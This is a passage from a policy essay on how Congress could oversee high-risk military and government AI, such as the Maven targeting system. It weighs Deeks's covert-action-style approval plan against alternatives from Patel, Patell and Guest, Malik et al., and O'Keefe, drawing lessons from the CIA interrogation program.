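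The committee's vote only partly supports Deeks's expectation that people will agree more easily on procedure. The committee accepted a set of reviews, but it also accepted three bans and discarded a procedure for making exceptions to one of them. Before the vote, Slotkin told NOTUS, in *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*, that she expected her legislation to be in the committee's starting text, and that this would mean both parties agreed on it. The bans may have been easy to accept because they would change little. During the dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon had said its guidelines already prohibited using AI for mass surveillance or letting it decide on its own to kill someone.

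The House version is less detailed and would let the Pentagon write most of the rules. As Just Security described it shortly before passage, one section would create a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Another would require the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons and extend it to AI that materially influences decisions about the use of force.

The House passed its bill 216 to 212 on July 22, with an unrelated measure on voter eligibility attached. On July 14, the Senate voted 50 to 46 to limit debate on whether to take up its committee's bill, short of the 60 votes needed. LegiScan's record of the Senate bill, *US SB4784* (2026), ends with another motion to take it up on July 27. Congress had apparently not finished by October 6, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*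 (2026) to the leaders of both armed services committees. As of early December, it is unclear whether the two chambers have agreed on a final text or which of the AI provisions would be in it. Congress typically votes on the compromise version in December or January.

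## How well does covert action law fit AI systems?

Covert action and high-risk AI raise similar problems of control. A few officials make dangerous decisions in secret, and the courts, the public and most of Congress learn about them too late to question them. Responsibility is also hard to trace. The Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from Deeks's book, gives the example of a drone strike that kills civilians, where secrecy can keep outsiders from learning even whether the CIA or the Defense Department carried it out. AI makes it even harder to tell who is at fault, and Deeks calls the combination "double unaccountability". She notes that Volvo avoided the problem with its self-driving cars by accepting responsibility for accidents in advance. A president who signed an AI Determination would do something similar.

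The comparison is weaker in one respect, because officials tend to understand covert action better than AI. Many national security officials have dealt with covert action repeatedly and know how agencies plan it, but few have that experience with AI. Staff of the National Security Commission on AI, a group of experts that Congress created, interviewed officials at several levels who freely admitted that they did not understand basic AI concepts. A president can probably judge the wisdom of a coup more easily than the reliability of a targeting model, and would have to rely more on specialists before approving the model's use.

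### AI that runs all the time

Patel argues that the covert action and war powers models presume "a discrete set of identifiable actions". A coup or a raid has a beginning and an end, but AI that supports commanders on the battlefield may run continuously, so Congress would have to decide which of the system's decisions or incidents require a notice.

The 2026 war with Iran shows how difficult that would be. The Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon, combines intelligence from many sources on one map and marks possible targets. It also ranks the forces that could hit them and lets a user order the strike. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before and an average of more than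 one every 90 seconds. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, counted 17,000 targets in 40 days of American and Israeli strikes, according to Just Security.

If the president had to report each AI-assisted strike, the committees might have received a thousand notices on the first day. Reviewing everything the software produces would be even less realistic. Maven's users process up to 6 million pages of text a day on the top-secret network, according to the Pentagon's sworn statement about Grok, described in C4ISRNET's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026).

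Deeks's plan avoids this problem because one AI Determination could cover Maven as a whole, followed by reports of significant failures and changes. Requiring approval for anything smaller seems unworkable for a system this busy.

But Maven keeps changing. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number had since grown significantly. CSIS estimates that Maven's users rose from 20,000 in May 2025 to about 80,000 a year later. It is not even clear which language model Maven uses. News reports said the military used Anthropic's Claude through Maven during the war, while the sworn statement credited Grok. The public learned about Grok's role only because the government was trying to stop a lawsuit over air pollution from the gas turbines that power xAI's data centers.

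A new model could make different mistakes from the old one, even if a brief description of the tool stayed the same. In her essay, Deeks does not say whether replacing the model would be a "significant change". Congress could settle this by listing changes that always count as significant, such as a new underlying model, a new type of target or less human review.

Failures are also hard to define. Early in the war, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. Nobody has publicly attributed it to an AI error. By July, according to Just Security, the latest reporting indicated that commanders had bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence, and the Pentagon had not publicly completed its investigation. If the president had to report only the tool's failures, an agency could delay the report until it decided whether the tool had failed. A rule that covered any strike that killed civilians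 after AI helped select the target would bring the case to Congress sooner.

Small errors also add up. If software misidentified 1 percent of 1,000 targets a day and the people checking them missed the mistakes, there would be ten wrong targets every day, and an agency might consider each one too minor to report. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that early American use of military AI in Somalia had reduced civilian harm. To assess such effects, Congress would need regular figures on strikes, errors and civilian deaths, not just reports on individual failures. Deeks's proposed duty to keep the committees "fully and currently informed" could include those figures if the statute required them.

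### A signature does not explain the AI

Rozenshtein objected that presidential approval and hearings do not explain the AI itself. In the Lawfare interview, he imagined an official telling Congress that a system's error rate was low, but that nobody knew why it had authorized one missile strike rather than another. Deeks conceded that oversight could help only indirectly, by pressing officials for explanations or cutting off funding.

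Pressing for explanations may achieve little because, as Deeks warned, an AI system's explanation can be plausible but false. If committees accept any sensible-sounding explanation, officials have little reason to find out whether it is true. Committees would need to ask for tests of the explanations. For example, if the system's explanation for marking a truck as a target is the truck's shape, engineers could change the shape in the image and see whether the system still marks the truck.

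Deeks illustrated a funding cut-off with an imagined system that had found a missile site in the mountains but had also led the military to bomb a village by mistake a couple of times. Maven may be getting easier to control through its budget. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense directed that it become a program of record, which is a formal part of the Pentagon's budget. The department then requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system for fiscal 2027. But the military now uses Maven for so many tasks that cutting its funding would be drastic, and Deeks acknowledged that funding is a "blunter tool".

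Congress would also have to decide what to compare the error rate with. Rozenshtein argued that if one bad accident delays self-driving cars, more people may die because human drivers are worse. Similarly, a targeting system that makes mistakes might still kill fewer civilians than tired or angry soldiers would. Deeks found this argument reasonable but thought it would be very hard to build an autonomous weapon that people could trust to follow the laws of war.

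To explain why, she described an experiment by Lisa Shay and colleagues, who asked 52 programmers in three groups to write software that enforced a speed limit. One group was to follow the letter of the law, another its intent, and the third a detailed specification. When the researchers ran the programs on the same real driving data, the number of tickets varied widely between groups. The programmers had to decide, for instance, whether three seconds of speeding deserved a ticket as much as three minutes did.

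The experiment also suggests a way for oversight to get closer to the inner box. Human designers make choices like these and can write them down. An AI Determination could state how confident a system must be before it marks a person as a target, or how old the intelligence it uses may be. Lawyers and committee staff could then question those choices, even if nobody could explain why the system gave a particular answer.

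### Expertise and political will

Patel doubts that members of Congress and their staffs could evaluate information about AI systems even if they received it. Deeks largely concedes the point in her book. She writes that Congress has had "persistent challenges" in understanding highly classified programs that involve complex technology, even when committees gain access to them. Her main remedy is the joint committee on AI with a permanent staff. Patel would also strengthen the offices that protect privacy and civil liberties inside the agencies, by requiring minimum staffing and making their officials answerable to the committees. These officials could help the committees work out what to ask.

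Expertise will not help if rivalry with China makes Congress unwilling to use it. Rozenshtein suggested that members might regret the accidental bombing of a village but would not slow down because of it. Deeks replied, "You might well be right."

Deeks hoped that allies in NATO and the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of five English-speaking countries, would be more cautious, partly for legal reasons. The United States might then slow down to keep their cooperation. Some NATO allies already use Maven, so they have a reason to ask how it works. Like the former national security officials Michèle Flournoy and Avril Haines before her, Deeks also saw a possible commercial advantage in testing, since foreign buyers may prefer well-tested American systems to Chinese ones. American commanders also want weapons they can trust. The executive therefore has a reason to test its systems, but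 not much reason to tell Congress about them.

Congress has shown more interest in 2026 than Rozenshtein's question implied. Besides the Senate bills, there was a hearing on September 16, which Oliverio (2026) covered in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Witnesses told members that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. If they are right, a president's signed approval of an AI tool will not make up for hurried approvals of individual strikes.

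Patel did not expect technology companies to restrain the government either. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon partly proved her wrong, but Google, SpaceX and OpenAI have since agreed to provide their technology on classified networks.

### Gaps in the law that Deeks would copy

Covert action law has weaknesses of its own, which Patell and Guest (2026) discuss in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They worry that a rival country might attack the United States if it feared that powerful AI would let Washington threaten its survival. They suggest that the United States could help reassure such a rival by making it harder for a president to strike without Congress knowing.

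They suggest replacing "a timely fashion" with a fixed period to address late notice, and abolishing the option to renew a Gang of Eight briefing restriction after 180 days. They would also require notice to the armed services and foreign affairs committees when a covert action plausibly amounts to a use of force. Congress could write these changes into an AI statute from the start.

The exclusion for traditional military activities would be a bigger problem, because an AI statute that copied it would miss most AI used in targeting. The Iran war, for example, was an open conflict under military command, so covert action law would not have required a finding for Maven. Deeks's essay does not mention the exclusion, and her examples of autonomous weapons make sense only if it does not apply.

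The Pentagon also restricts information about its most sensitive technology through special access programs. The secretary of defense can limit reports on some of these programs to the chair, the senior minority member and two staff members of each defense and intelligence committee. Patell and Guest suggest barring such limits for weapons derived from AI. They also found that a 2014 war powers bill might miss an AI-enabled first strike, which could involve no troops and be over in hours. The bill defined a significant armed conflict as combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. Deeks's test would still cover such a strike because the test depends on the risk to life.

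The CIA's detention and interrogation program after the September 11 attacks is a useful test of these repairs. In his response to the Senate's investigation, the CIA director spoke of the need to strengthen oversight of "CIA covert action programs". The resulting report, the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014), drew on more than 6.3 million pages of CIA records. Senator Dianne Feinstein, the committee's chair, presented its findings in a speech printed in the Congressional Record's *Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014). The CIA had detained at least 119 people and used coercive methods on some of them that she said amounted to torture.

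Only the committee's chairman and vice chairman received details of the CIA's interrogations before September 6, 2006. The other members first heard about them that day, when President George W. Bush publicly acknowledged the agency's secret prisons. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Senate report says CIA repeatedly misled policymakers about interrogation program* (2014), Senator Bob Graham, then the chairman, sent the CIA several requests for information in 2002. The agency knew he would retire in January 2003 and put off further briefings until he had left.

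In 2005 CIA personnel destroyed videotapes of two detainees' interrogations, shortly after the agency's lawyers raised concerns that Congress might find out about the tapes. After the *New York Times* revealed this in 2007, the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, told a congressional committee, which had not known the tapes existed, that destroying them had been acceptable partly because Congress had not asked for them.

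Patell and Guest's repairs would have helped with some of this, because without renewable restrictions the whole committee would have learned about the program years earlier. But a deadline would not have made the briefings accurate. The study found that the CIA had given inaccurate information about the program to Congress, the Justice Department and the White House. The committee's staff checked 20 cases that the CIA had presented as successes of coercive interrogation, and concluded that the CIA was wrong about all of them.

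The study is contested. The committee approved it by 9 votes to 6, and opposing members quoted in MPR News' *Report says CIA misled Senate, White House on interrogation program* (2014) agreed with CIA director John Brennan's earlier description of it as "not objective" and a "prosecutor's brief". However, much of that dispute was about whether the interrogations had worked. Whichever side was right about that, the late briefing of the full committee and the destruction of the tapes matter for an AI statute.

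If the study is right about the White House, the problem goes beyond Congress. Deeks would require the president to conclude that an AI tool's benefits outweigh its risks, but most of the evidence would come from the agency that wanted to use it. An AI statute should therefore require agencies to keep test results and records of how each system is used, and to let committee staff examine them. The Senate investigators could reconstruct the CIA program because its officers had written cables and emails at the time. AI systems can record inputs and outputs automatically, but the requirement to do so has to be in place before anything goes wrong.

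### Questioning witnesses, or requiring consent

A notice is also more useful if Congress can question the people who reviewed the system. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, propose this for offensive cyber weapons that can act without a person approving each attack and might harm civilian infrastructure. Within 72 hours of authorizing such a weapon, the government would have to notify a legislative committee with access to classified information. It would have to identify the possible targets and foreseeable side effects, and confirm that officials had assessed whether the harm was proportionate. The committee could then question the technical staff who had reviewed the weapon in a closed session.

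Malik and colleagues reason that a misleading report is easy to write, but misleading testimony is hard to keep consistent through several rounds of questions. For instance, a witness who never examined the authorization may be unable to say what it contained. They acknowledge that they know of no direct test of this idea in classified oversight, and that some political scientists have long argued that legislators avoid this kind of questioning because it takes so much work. They hope that a dated notice about a specific weapon will make the work more manageable.

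The CIA program suggests that Congress should not rely on testimony alone. Hayden testified in person, and the committee learned how misleading his account was only after its staff read the CIA's cables. Questioning the engineers who tested a system might work better than questioning the head of an agency, especially if the committee already has their test results.

Malik and colleagues also recognized that if their rule's duty to notify depends on an internal review, the government can avoid it by never completing the review. They would therefore count the 72 hours from when an official authorizes the weapon. Deeks's plan has the same weakness, since an agency could avoid presidential approval by never classifying a tool as high-risk. Congress could reduce the problem by naming some kinds of tools that always need approval.

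The 72-hour limit would tighten reporting less than Malik and colleagues suggest. Congress already requires notice within 48 hours of sensitive military cyber operations, though they describe American reporting on such operations as quarterly briefings. Their proposal would add notice of the weapon's authorization, possibly before the weapon has attacked anything.

None of this lets Congress block an AI deployment. In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026) proposes that Congress ban AI by default in certain areas of government, which he calls Protected Use Cases. To use a system in one of them, the president would submit a detailed proposal with test results, safeguards and a list of who could use the system and for what. Congress could negotiate changes and would then vote on an ordinary bill to permit it. Because the bill would have to pass both chambers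 and go to the president, this avoids the constitutional problem of letting a single committee block a weapon. Federal employees who willfully broke the ban could face civil and criminal penalties, as could companies that willfully helped them.

O'Keefe is mainly concerned with power at home. He suggests protecting criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and the use of the military inside the United States. He argues that soldiers and civil servants restrain a president because they can refuse illegal orders and may fear prosecution. An obedient AI system would have no such fear, and it could replace a whole bureaucracy. In military targeting exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using Maven software matched the performance of a team from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff.

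The two plans overlap on tools that lead to detention or prosecution, but if Congress does nothing, the agency may use the tool under Deeks's statute and may not under O'Keefe's. That makes O'Keefe's plan a much stronger check, but a deadlocked Congress could keep useful software out of government for years. His plan would work especially badly for secret foreign operations, since Congress would normally have to debate and pass a public law about a tool whose existence the government wanted to hide.

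O'Keefe would reduce the delays by approving some things in advance, including testing, narrow AI systems that seem unlikely to threaten liberty, and routine updates to systems that Congress has already permitted. He would also create a congressional AI office with technical experts, separate staff for each party and secure facilities for examining classified systems. He admits that these resources are "unlikely to wake Congress from its current slumber".
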